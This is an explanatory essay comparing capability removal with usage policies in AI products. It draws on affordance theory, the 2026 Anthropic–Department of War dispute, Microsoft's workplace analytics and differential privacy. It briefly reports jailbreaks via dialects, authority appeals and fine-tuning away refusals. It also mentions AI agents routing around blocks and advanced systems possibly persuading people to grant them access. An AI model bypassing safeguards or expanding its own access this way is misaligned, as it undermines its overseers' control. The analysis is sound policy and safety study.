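# Removing capabilities from AI products instead of forbidding their misuse

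## What is the difference between removing a capability and forbidding a use?

A company that sells an AI product can try to prevent a harmful use by forbidding it or by removing a capability it depends on. Forbidding a use means writing a policy on what customers may do and enforcing it, for example by having the model refuse requests or by closing accounts. Removing a capability means designing the product without something the use needs, such as a screen for it, a command that other programs can call, the data it would draw on, or a trained ability in the model. Lawyers debated the same choice for the early internet in the 1990s, and privacy engineers took it up for databases in the 2000s.

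In an invented example, a vendor sells a job interview assistant that summarises each candidate's answers. It has no screen for scoring or ranking candidates and no field for health, ethnicity or religion. A rival product writes the same summaries, but it also scores and ranks every candidate and has fields for all three traits. Its vendor's terms of service forbid customers to reject anyone on the score alone or to use those fields in a hiring decision.

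A recruiter can break that rule in the rival product with one click, and only conscience or fear of the consequences can stop them. With the interview assistant, the same recruiter first has to find a method, such as pasting the summaries into a general-purpose chatbot and asking for a ranking. This obstacle works whether or not anyone is watching, though a recruiter with enough reason will still get past it.

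### What an affordance is

Designers use the word "affordance" for an action that a product makes available to a particular user. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, to mean what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance in this sense depends on both the object and the actor. A ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child, and a hand that can grasp a five-inch cube cannot grasp a ten-inch one. Gibson also noted that one object has many affordances. A person can throw a stone or use it as a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob.

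Both observations apply to the interview assistant. Leaving out the ranking screen stops a recruiter who uses only what is on the screen, but it hardly hinders a programmer. The language model inside the product is like the stone. Its ability to summarise twelve interviews probably brings with it much of the ability to rank them, so the vendor who leaves out the ranking screen takes an affordance away from the recruiter without changing the model.

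Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in the 1980s and later regretted how designers used it. His paper *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999) distinguishes real affordances, the actions that are possible, from perceived ones, the actions a user believes are possible. A computer user can click anywhere on the screen, and an icon only shows where a click will do something useful. Locking the mouse button would change the real affordance. Norman also distinguished physical constraints, which nobody can ignore, from conventions, which people can violate. Terms of service that forbid a use work much like a convention. If a vendor hides a ranking button but leaves the ranking function running, it has changed only the perceived affordance.

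Not every technical change removes a capability. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) offers a criterion called an affordance threshold. A technical difference counts only if it changes what the people involved can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision. Better predictive accuracy alone does not meet the threshold. By that criterion, adding a sortable column of scores would put the interview assistant in a different category, but sharpening its summaries would not.

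### Why removal is a matter of degree

A wooden privacy fence and a perimeter rope both keep people off a property, but with unequal force. After a student asked her about the difference, the sociologist Jenny Davis proposed four verbs for how strongly a design pushes or resists, in a 2015 post on The Society Pages, a sociology site. In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) set out a scale of six verbs and rejected the idea that an object simply affords an action or does not. The examples below are invented.

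| Term | What the design does | Example in interview software |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pushes towards an action that the user can easily skip | An optional box for the recruiter's notes |
| Demand | Makes use conditional on an action | Recording starts only after the recruiter confirms the candidate's consent |
| Encourage | Makes an action easy and appealing | The candidate list opens already sorted by score |
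| Discourage | Makes an action awkward | Ranking sits behind three menus and a warning |
| Refuse | Blocks an action | The product contains no ranking function |
| Allow | Leaves the action open without pushing either way | Recruiters can export summaries to a spreadsheet |

Where a design falls on the scale depends on who is using it. Davis told Laddapong (2021), in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, that three conditions matter: perception, or what a person knows about the product's functions; dexterity, or the skill to operate it; and cultural and institutional legitimacy, or the social support for that person's use of it. Kozlowska (2021), summarizing Davis's book in *How Artifacts Afford*, writes that the same object may therefore request something of one person and demand it of another. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI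 interfaces* (2024) applies the scale to AI products and gives technical literacy as an example of such a condition.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), which Davis co-authored, describes "demand" and "refuse" as the two mechanisms that users cannot work around. In a more cautious 2015 post, Davis argued that people can rebuff even a demand if they accept the trouble, as when someone jailbreaks an iPhone or builds a home-made capsule for a Keurig coffee machine. The earlier view fits software better. A recruiter can copy any text they can read, and a refusal in one product is of little use when another product on the same desk will do the job. So "refuse" is best read as the high end of a scale of effort, where the effort needed to get around it differs for each user.

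A written ban alone sits near the other end of the scale. Coggins and colleagues applied the scale to OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. They found that it requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, demands evaluation of none, and allows the chief executive to overrule the internal safety advisers. They also point out that the framework is materially a PDF file. These are a company's rules for itself, and rules for customers may be more strongly enforced, but a customer rule with no enforcement also amounts to a request.

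Researchers in AI safety apply "affordance" to a different actor, the AI system itself. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to the system. A model may be capable of writing to strangers, but it cannot exercise that capability without access to an email service. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, which determine what the system may do with the access it has. If the interview assistant could reach the vendor's email server, "sending rejections" would be an affordance of both the software and the recruiter, and removing it from one would not remove it from the other.

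### Code as regulation and privacy by architecture

The argument that design governs behaviour alongside law owes much to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) names four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Law imposes sanctions after the fact. Architecture is the world as a person finds it, such as a wall that blocks the view or a library without a ramp. Online, the architecture is software and hardware, which Lessig called code. Most people do not choose whether to obey code. Lessig allowed one exception, that "hackers are special", which concedes that how strongly code constrains people depends on their skill.

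His best illustration is a pair of university networks. At Chicago, anyone could plug any machine into a wall jack and use the internet anonymously. At Harvard, only members of the university could connect, after registering their machines, and the university could trace what each machine did. Each design followed from an administrator's decision. Chicago's provost, a free-speech scholar, had told the technicians that users should have the right to communicate anonymously. Harvard also had a rule against anonymous speech, so its network design backed up a prohibition.

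Two years later Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, added that "architectures are not binary". A website for adults could require a certificate that proves only a visitor's age, or one that also discloses name, address and occupation. The essay also describes RealJukebox, a music program that secretly inspected users' hard disks and reported back to its maker, RealNetworks. After the discovery the company promised not to collect such data, but a promise of that kind leaves a company able to collect it. Lessig thought a technical standard might help, but he also wanted a law that treated the data as the user's property, so he was not proposing to replace law with code.

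He also worried about who decides. When a vendor removes a function, it makes a rule for all its customers without the debate a legislature would hold. That is a fair objection to removal in general. It has less force where customers can switch to a competitor, but their ability to switch also makes the removal less effective.

*Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) draws this contrast between privacy by policy, in which a company tells people what it does with their data and offers them choices, and privacy by architecture, in which it minimises the identifiable data it collects. The rival interview product relies on policy because it has a field for religion and a rule about that field, while the interview assistant relies on architecture because it has no such field.

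Spiekermann (2012), in *The Challenges of Privacy by Design*, later ranked the options. Systems that maximise the user's control and minimise the provider's involvement come first. Where these are not feasible, designers can use defaults that the software enforces, such as automatic erasure, and after that clear notices. Spiekermann conceded that the reasons against the first option are often commercial, because personal data is the central asset of many companies and strict privacy limits what they can do with it. A vendor that removes a function may therefore want to restore it later. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, found that privacy-enhancing technologies had not become standard practice, apart from a few exceptions such as encryption.

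### Where a removal sits and who may want to undo it

An AI product offers five places, or layers, at which a vendor can make a removal.

| Layer | What it consists of | A removal in the interview assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The screens, buttons and fields that people see | No ranking screen |
| API (application programming interface) | The commands through which other programs use the product | No command that returns a score |
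| Data | What the product collects and stores | No record of health, ethnicity or religion |
| Weights | The numerical parameters that hold the model's trained abilities | A model that cannot rate candidates |
| Deployment | The tools, permissions and surroundings in which the model runs | No access to the applicant database or to email |

Removing a capability at one layer of a product does not remove it at the others. The interview assistant, as described, has removals in its interface and its data, but its model can presumably still rank people. If the vendor adds a free-text box to the summary page, a recruiter can type "put these in order of suitability" and may well get an answer. A capability can also be available on several surfaces, such as a website, a phone app and an API, and removing it from one leaves it available on the rest.

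Those who may want a removed use back differ mostly in their resources and access. A casual user has the product's screen and a few spare minutes. A motivated customer, such as a firm that hires hundreds of people a year, has staff and a budget. A developer can write software against the API or connect the product to another one. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can alter the model without asking the vendor. The vendor can restore a missing screen in its next release, which takes some engineering time and may cause some embarrassment. A state can order a vendor to build a function or hand over data, and the main difficulties it faces are legal and political.

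AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, are a less familiar part of this group. An agent may find another way to reach a blocked result. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade people to give them more access, or get around the restrictions on their own.

### The rebuild-cost test

One comparison covers most of these cases. A removal deters an actor when the rebuild cost plus the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

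*C* + *p* × *L* > *G*

Here *C* is the least time, money and skill this actor needs to restore the use by any route, including routes outside the product. *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss that follows detection, and *G* is what the actor gains from the use. For a plain prohibition, *C* is zero because the product already contains the means, so only the penalty can deter the actor.

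Invented numbers for the interview software illustrate the test. Suppose that ranking by hand takes three minutes per candidate and that an hour of staff time costs $40. Automatic ranking then saves $24 for a manager with 12 candidates and $400 for a recruiter with 200. The rival product's vendor has a 5% chance of noticing a forbidden ranking in its logs, and the resulting suspension costs the customer $400, so the expected penalty is $20. Users of the interview assistant can rank candidates with an outside chatbot instead. Working out how would take the manager 45 minutes ($30) and the recruiter two hours ($80). The assistant's vendor cannot see the chatbot, so the expected penalty for using it is zero.

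| User and product | Gain | Rebuild cost | Expected penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, rival | $24 | $0 | $20 | Ranks |
| Manager, interview assistant | $24 | $30 | $0 | Gives up |
| Recruiter, rival | $400 | $0 | $20 | Ranks |
| Recruiter, interview assistant | $400 | $80 | $0 | Ranks with the chatbot |

On these figures, the removal stops the manager but only inconveniences the recruiter, who also moves to where the vendor can't see the ranking. If a law also gave the hiring firm a 1% risk of a $35,000 fine for each automatic ranking, wherever it takes place, every expected penalty would rise by $350. With the rival product, the recruiter would face $370 against a gain of $400 and would still rank. With the interview assistant, the total would be $430 and the recruiter would stop, which neither the removal nor the fine would achieve alone.

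Scale can undo this result. A firm that fills 50 such vacancies a year might pay a developer $1,500 for a script that does the copying and ranking. Over the year, the script costs $30 per vacancy, which lowers the total to $380, again below the gain. When determined users, those willing to spend time, money or skill on restoring a use, get past an obstacle that stops everyone else, they usually do it with a rebuild that someone pays for once and then uses many times.

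The arithmetic leaves out people who follow a rule because it is a rule, and the rival's ban may be enough for them. It also fits some actors better than others. A state weighs legal authority and public reaction more than staff hours. An AI agent pays no fines, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from the effort of rebuilding the capability.

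## How do usage policies work, and what can architecture add to them?

A usage policy, the provider's written rules for its customers, cannot prevent harmful use by itself. The provider also needs a way to notice breaches and a penalty it is able and willing to impose. If any of these is missing, customers may be free to ignore the rules. Architecture can close some of these gaps, and the two approaches came into conflict in a dispute over military AI in early 2026.

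### From written rule to penalty

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of large general-purpose models and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had the most, with 69. OpenAI had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content, but only seven explicitly restricted weapons-related content. Developers make these rules legally binding by writing them into terms of service or model licences, and they typically reserve the right to limit a user's queries or ban the account.

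A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for breaches by inspecting prompts and answers. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, has few ways to learn what happens to the copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, which the company released under an open licence with a usage policy. OpenAI gets no sign when someone breaks that policy on their own computer. Klyman adds that model weights may not qualify for copyright, which casts doubt on licences that rely on it.

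Resellers complicate enforcement further. Amazon Web Services offered models from seven developers with differing policies, and Klyman found little evidence that such resellers enforced each developer's rules.

A provider's willingness to enforce its policies is harder to judge from outside, because enforcement can lose it customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Few providers publish such figures. Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, and that the EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their policies to regulators but not to enforce them.

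Terms that large customers negotiate in private were still hard to see in 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the news site The Intercept had to sue for the US military's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It obtained more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted.

A poorly enforced rule still has some effect. Klyman expects companies to comply because they fear legal trouble, and points out that most users don't want to generate prohibited content anyway. But Klyman doubts that a policy changes the average individual's behavior much.

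### Removing a capability and enforcing a rule automatically

Much enforcement now happens in software. A provider can train its model to refuse certain requests. It can also run a classifier, a separate program that checks prompts and answers and can block them. Users may find it hard to tell either measure from removing a capability, since in each case they do not get what they asked for.

The difference appears when the control fails. Suppose the vendor of the rival interview product, which can rank candidates and has a health field, adds a classifier to block ranking by health. The classifier blocks "put the healthiest first" but misses a recruiter's request for "the people least likely to take sick leave". The product delivers the ranking because it still has the function and the data. The interview assistant has no health field, so it has no health records to use for the same request.

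Such failures are common. Klyman cites researchers who got past refusals and filters by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority. Others removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset) through the provider's own API.

Automatic enforcement is still a large improvement on a bare rule because it acts on every request and can act before the harm occurs. But the provider can loosen it without building anything new. A practical way to classify a safeguard is to ask whether switching it off would make the capability available. If it would, the provider is enforcing a rule.

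### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War, as the current administration calls the Department of Defense, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's policy for the Department, which permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

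The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic supplied the model to the Department or to a contractor and had no access to it afterwards. It could not read the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the monitoring software could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores, so Anthropic had no technical means of noticing a breach.

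Anthropic could still ask how Claude was used, but doing so caused trouble. One of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that link the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Emil Michael, a senior Department official, later wrote that the enquiry raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

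By then the two sides were negotiating over the policy. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not rule out this kind of surveillance. On weapons, his main objection was that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable.

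The Department said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, as Fortune (2026) reported on February 27. It objected to a supplier having a say in such matters. At a meeting on February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

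Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Department and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department that same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of OpenAI's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI argued that these limits were more enforceable than Anthropic's because it had several kinds of safeguard, while other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies.

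Those safeguards work in different ways. In the table, an edge device is equipment in the field, such as a drone, that runs a model itself instead of contacting a data centre.

| Safeguard | Kind | Red lines it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment, with no models on edge devices | Removal at the deployment layer | Autonomous weapons, in part |
| Only models with safety training | Automatic enforcement | All three |
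| Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | Automatic detection and enforcement | All three |
| Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers | Detection by people | All three |
| Contract terms, with a right to terminate after a breach | Rule and penalty | All three |
| No service to intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement | Rule, or a removal if OpenAI gives those agencies no access | Mainly surveillance |

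Withholding edge deployment is the only clear removal of a capability here, and it bears on one red line, autonomous weapons. Surveillance and automated decisions use stored records, so a data centre is the obvious place to run them. OpenAI's answers are consistent with this. To explain why its models cannot power autonomous weapons, it cites cloud-only deployment, the contract, the law and its "safety stack" (the safeguards it runs around the model). For mass surveillance, it cites all of these except cloud-only deployment.

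Even for weapons, keeping the model off the device offers only partial protection. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is plausible for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a weapon with a dependable connection. The Department can also turn to other models, which makes the missing capability easier to replace. It has contracts with other AI companies, and it could put an open-weight model on a drone, although OpenAI's gpt-oss models handle only text and would be a limited substitute.

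The cloud arrangement also lets OpenAI check requests against all three red lines and update those checks, because the model stays where OpenAI's own software runs. This is probably the more important effect. Anthropic gave up that ability when it handed over its model. The architecture leaves the model capable of surveillance, but it gives OpenAI a way to detect violations of the rule against it.

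It is uncertain how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Its announcement does not give the classifiers' error rates, the number of cleared staff or a description of what those staff can read. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he was a competitor whose company had just lost its place.

Customers can also negotiate over how often a model refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Department both said the document was a draft and the signed contract contains no such clause. A government lawyer had first confirmed that it was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Whichever account is right, the Department wanted weaker automatic enforcement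 and thought it could get it by contract.

### Can a cloud model still support targeting or surveillance?

Critics object that a model can contribute a great deal to a strike without running on the weapon. Developments Today's *A Deal With Far-Reaching Implications* cites target identification and damage assessment, where the distinction between a decision-support tool and an autonomous system becomes unclear. For example, a cloud model might review drone footage and propose forty targets, and an officer might approve each one in a few seconds. The model would not run on an edge device, and a human would formally make every decision.

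An AI model can have a limited role and still be close to a weapon. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two defence companies in a Pentagon contest for drone-swarm software. According to two people familiar with the matter, its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or take part in targeting. That limit depends on what the partners agree to build, because a model that can translate orders can probably also suggest them.

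Limits on the system's use therefore depend largely on the contract, whose wording on weapons is conditional. It bars the Department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control.

The surveillance clause attracted more criticism. The text that OpenAI first published ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Fortune (2026) reported on March 2 that the technology writer Mike Masnick had argued this text still allowed domestic surveillance. That day OpenAI announced additional language that bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. The ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data, which directly addresses Amodei's example of purchased records.

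A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" were a "get out of jail free card", presumably because an agency could describe data on Americans as an accidental by-product of another search. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe that the contract excluded agencies such as the NSA. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

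OpenAI replied that the safeguards work together. It said that the Department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal, that the contract now states this explicitly, and that classifiers and cleared staff can check what happens. OpenAI also addressed the worry that the government might change the rules, saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for one Department policy, the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but has no general sentence that ties the contract to the current versions of the others.

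None of this removes the model's ability to analyse surveillance data, so OpenAI's reply to the objection depends on how well its contract and monitoring work. Monitoring is difficult because a request to summarise one person's movements may look the same whether that person is a foreign agent or an American citizen.

### What has happened since

The dispute with Anthropic went to two courts, which judged the exclusion under different laws and reached opposite results. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The Department had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the court noted undisputed evidence that the company had no access to deployed models. The Department remained free to choose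 another vendor.

On September 25 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation made under a 2018 procurement law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that a company can create such a risk, even with good motives, by manipulating a product's design or operation to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no kill switch, but it would shape the behaviour of each new version through training, and the Department could not keep using old versions forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks government users had requested.

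This reasoning may matter for removals as well as rules, since a vendor that leaves out a function also shapes a product's design, and a broad reading of the majority's definition could cover that. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case more generally, arguing that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson's dissent read the law more narrowly, as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

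The Department's conduct was less sweeping than the majority's definition. By OpenAI's account, the Department accepted a cloud-only deployment with safeguards under OpenAI's control, which gave OpenAI more technical power over military use than Anthropic ever had. According to the appeals court, the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and placed its limits around that phrase.

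Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

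### What policies can do that removal cannot

Policies can allow a capability for one purpose and forbid it for another, which is the best argument for them. Anthropic allowed the Department to analyse foreign intelligence but forbade it to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Both tasks require the same skills, such as translation, summarising and finding patterns in records, so removing those skills to prevent the surveillance would also have prevented the permitted analysis. Similarly, a ranking from the interview software might be used to reject older applicants or to check whether past decisions had disadvantaged them.

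Policies also allow exceptions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. If Anthropic had trained the model without knowledge of these pathogens, it could not have provided that knowledge by making an exception.

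But someone has to grant an exception, and that takes time. Michael said that Anthropic had offered, in a meeting on December 4, 2025, to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if the Department called in real time. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". A military customer has an obvious reason not to depend on a supplier answering the phone during an operation.

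Policies are also faster to change than models. OpenAI and the Department added the surveillance language within three days of reaching their agreement. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers then test before approving.

A provider can weaken a policy just as fast. Klyman recounts that in January 2024 OpenAI deleted the line in its usage policies that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier.

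## Does leaving out a screen or a button stop the use?

A vendor that doubts users will follow a policy can start by removing a screen, a button or a column from the interface. This usually takes the least work of any removal, because the data and the model stay as they are. For the same reason, users can often find the capability elsewhere in the product. Microsoft had this problem when it removed employees' names from a workplace report in 2020.

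### Microsoft's Productivity Score

In late October 2020, Microsoft added a feature called Productivity Score to Microsoft 365, its suite of office software. It scored each organisation on how fully its staff used the suite, for example whether they shared files through the cloud or emailed them as attachments. It also showed employers what each named employee had done over a 28-day period, such as on how many days they had sent emails or used the chat. Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, wrote that this made the suite a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool", as GeekWire reported. Only people with certain administrative roles could open the data on named employees, according to Redmondmag (2020).

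That December, after a week of bad press, Microsoft said it was deleting the per-person view and would calculate five of the score's eight measures, such as communication and meetings, only for the organisation as a whole. The other three, which covered the condition of devices, apps and network connections, kept device identifiers so that IT staff could find faulty machines. Since most office laptops have one user, an identifier could often be traced to a person, but it revealed little about how that person worked.

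Microsoft promised that nobody would be able to use Productivity Score to see how an individual used the apps, but the promise covered only that product. The suite's other usage reports, on email, Teams chats and shared files, still showed names by default for the next nine months. Microsoft began hiding those names on September 1, 2021, but a global administrator, who has the highest level of access in a customer's organisation, can bring them back by unticking a box. The software logs the change.

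More intrusive tools also stayed in place. Privacy International's *WFH*, a 2022 investigation that drew on research by a University College London student, found that administrators could use the Teams admin centre to see how long an employee had spent on calls, how many messages they had exchanged and which device they had used. With Content Search, administrators could open people's emails, documents and private messages. Audit was off by default but could list everything a person did in the suite, including deleting emails and changing passwords. Employees got no notice when an administrator switched it on.

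Microsoft replied to Privacy International that most of its analytics were aggregate, that only a few IT roles could see the rest, and that IT staff need user-level data to assign licences and fix faults. This is a reasonable defence of the individual tools. An employer investigating harassment or a leak of trade secrets needs something like Content Search, which would have been harder to remove than a column of names.

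The change to Productivity Score made casual snooping harder. A department head who was curious about a colleague's habits now had to ask an administrator for another report, and the administrator might refuse. The change did much less to stop an employer that had decided to monitor its staff, because the administrator works for the employer and needed only a few minutes to rebuild what had been removed.

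### What employers can see in 2026

Microsoft has kept its promise within the original product. It replaced Productivity Score with Adoption Score in August 2022, and *Introducing Adoption Score* (Bell, 2022) repeated the commitment on individual data. Microsoft still calculates the score from organisation-level data, although administrators can now filter the results by group.

Meanwhile, Microsoft has built new ways to measure individuals' use of its AI assistant, Copilot. In October 2025 it began giving administrators a count of each user's prompts and active days. Team managers now have a dashboard too, which appears by default for teams of at least ten people, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft expands Copilot Dashboard to managers*.

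| Report | Who can open it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Score | Administrators and holders of certain reporting roles | Figures for the organisation or for groups within it |
| Copilot Dashboard | Managers for their own teams, senior leaders for the company | Copilot use by groups above a minimum size |
| Data export from the Copilot Dashboard | People with company-wide access, but not team managers | One row per employee per week, with a code in place of the name |
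| Copilot Chat usage report | Administrators and holders of certain reporting roles | Each user's prompts, active days and last activity, under a hidden name that a global administrator can reveal |

The data export comes closest to what Microsoft removed in 2020. Microsoft (2025) announced it as a way to track adoption and save on licences, and scheduled the general release for July 2026. It is on by default and covers six months. Each row includes the employee's organisation and job function, which may be enough to identify some people. A department's only lawyer would be easy to identify, and a colleague who took three weeks off in March would have a matching gap in the data. Employees can opt out of some of Microsoft's row-level analytics, but *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* notes that the opt-out does not apply to Copilot usage data.

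A count of prompts is a poor measure of anyone's work. Microsoft does not present it as one, but an employer could still use it that way. In 2026, team managers see mostly group figures, while executives and administrators can see data much closer to the individual level.

### Recovering one person's score from averages

Group figures can also reveal individuals. Suppose that a workplace product leaves out individual scores and shows only averages. Ten people on a team average 71 points. The manager changes a filter so that the group no longer includes Dana, and the remaining nine average 72. The ten scores add up to 710 and the nine to 648, so the manager can work out Dana's score:

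10 × 71 − 9 × 72 = 710 − 648 = 62

Vendors commonly respond with a minimum group size. Viva Insights, Microsoft's workplace analytics product, requires customers to set the minimum at five or more. That does not protect Dana, because the two groups have ten and nine members. The manager needs only two permitted groups that differ by one person, and filtering by office, job title or start date may well produce them.

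Rounding gives some protection. If the product rounds both averages to whole points, Dana's score could be anything from 52.5 to 71.5. Rounding to one decimal place narrows that range to about one point either way. Rounding works much better in large groups. With groups of 400 and 399 people, averages in whole points would reveal nothing useful about the one person who is only in the larger group.

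Viva Glint, Microsoft's employee survey product, has a more careful defence. According to *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*, it hides the score of any group with fewer than five responses. It may then hide another group so that nobody can work out the missing score with "simple math". It stops hiding groups once the hidden ones contain at least two responses in total, a minimum the customer can change.

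Hiding only two answers may not keep them private. In an example from Microsoft's *Understanding Viva Glint confidentiality*, a manager's 20 employees fall into four groups. One person answers in each of two groups, and six people answer in each of the other two. The product hides the two single answers and shows the scores for the other two groups. If the manager can also see the combined score for all 14 answers, they can subtract to find the sum of the two hidden answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, a sum of 2 means that both people gave the lowest mark, and a sum of 10 means that both gave the highest. The manager may not know who answered, but on a small team that can be easy to guess.

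Filters make the problem harder because people can use them to isolate a group the product should hide. Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* describes a setting that prevents this, but an administrator has to switch it on. To be safe, a product would have to check every selection against every other selection a user might compare it with. Ten filters that can each be set to "yes", "no" or "either" give 59,049 selections.

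### Random noise and its price

A more general remedy is to add a random error, or noise, to every average before showing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical theory of how much noise is needed to make the published figure almost equally likely whatever Dana's score was.

The amount depends on how far one person can move the result. If scores run from 0 to 100, a change in Dana's score can shift a ten-person average by at most 10 points. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its width, or scale, is the largest possible shift divided by a privacy parameter, written ε:

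scale = (100 ÷ 10) ÷ ε = 10 when ε = 1

With ε = 1, changing Dana's score can raise or lower the probability of any given published result by a factor of at most about 2.7 (*e* to the power of ε). Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about Dana.

This defeats the subtraction. The nine-person average needs slightly more noise, with a scale of about 11. The manager has to multiply the noisy averages by ten and nine, which multiplies the errors too. The estimate of Dana's score has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical error) of 200 points, though scores only run to 100.

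The noise also makes the average unreliable. Laplace noise with a scale of 10 has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and more than a third of the published averages would be wrong by over 10 points. A manager could not tell whether a team that scored 65 last month and 71 this month had improved. The error shrinks as the group grows, because each person then has less influence on the average.

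| People in the group | Laplace scale for ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.14 points |

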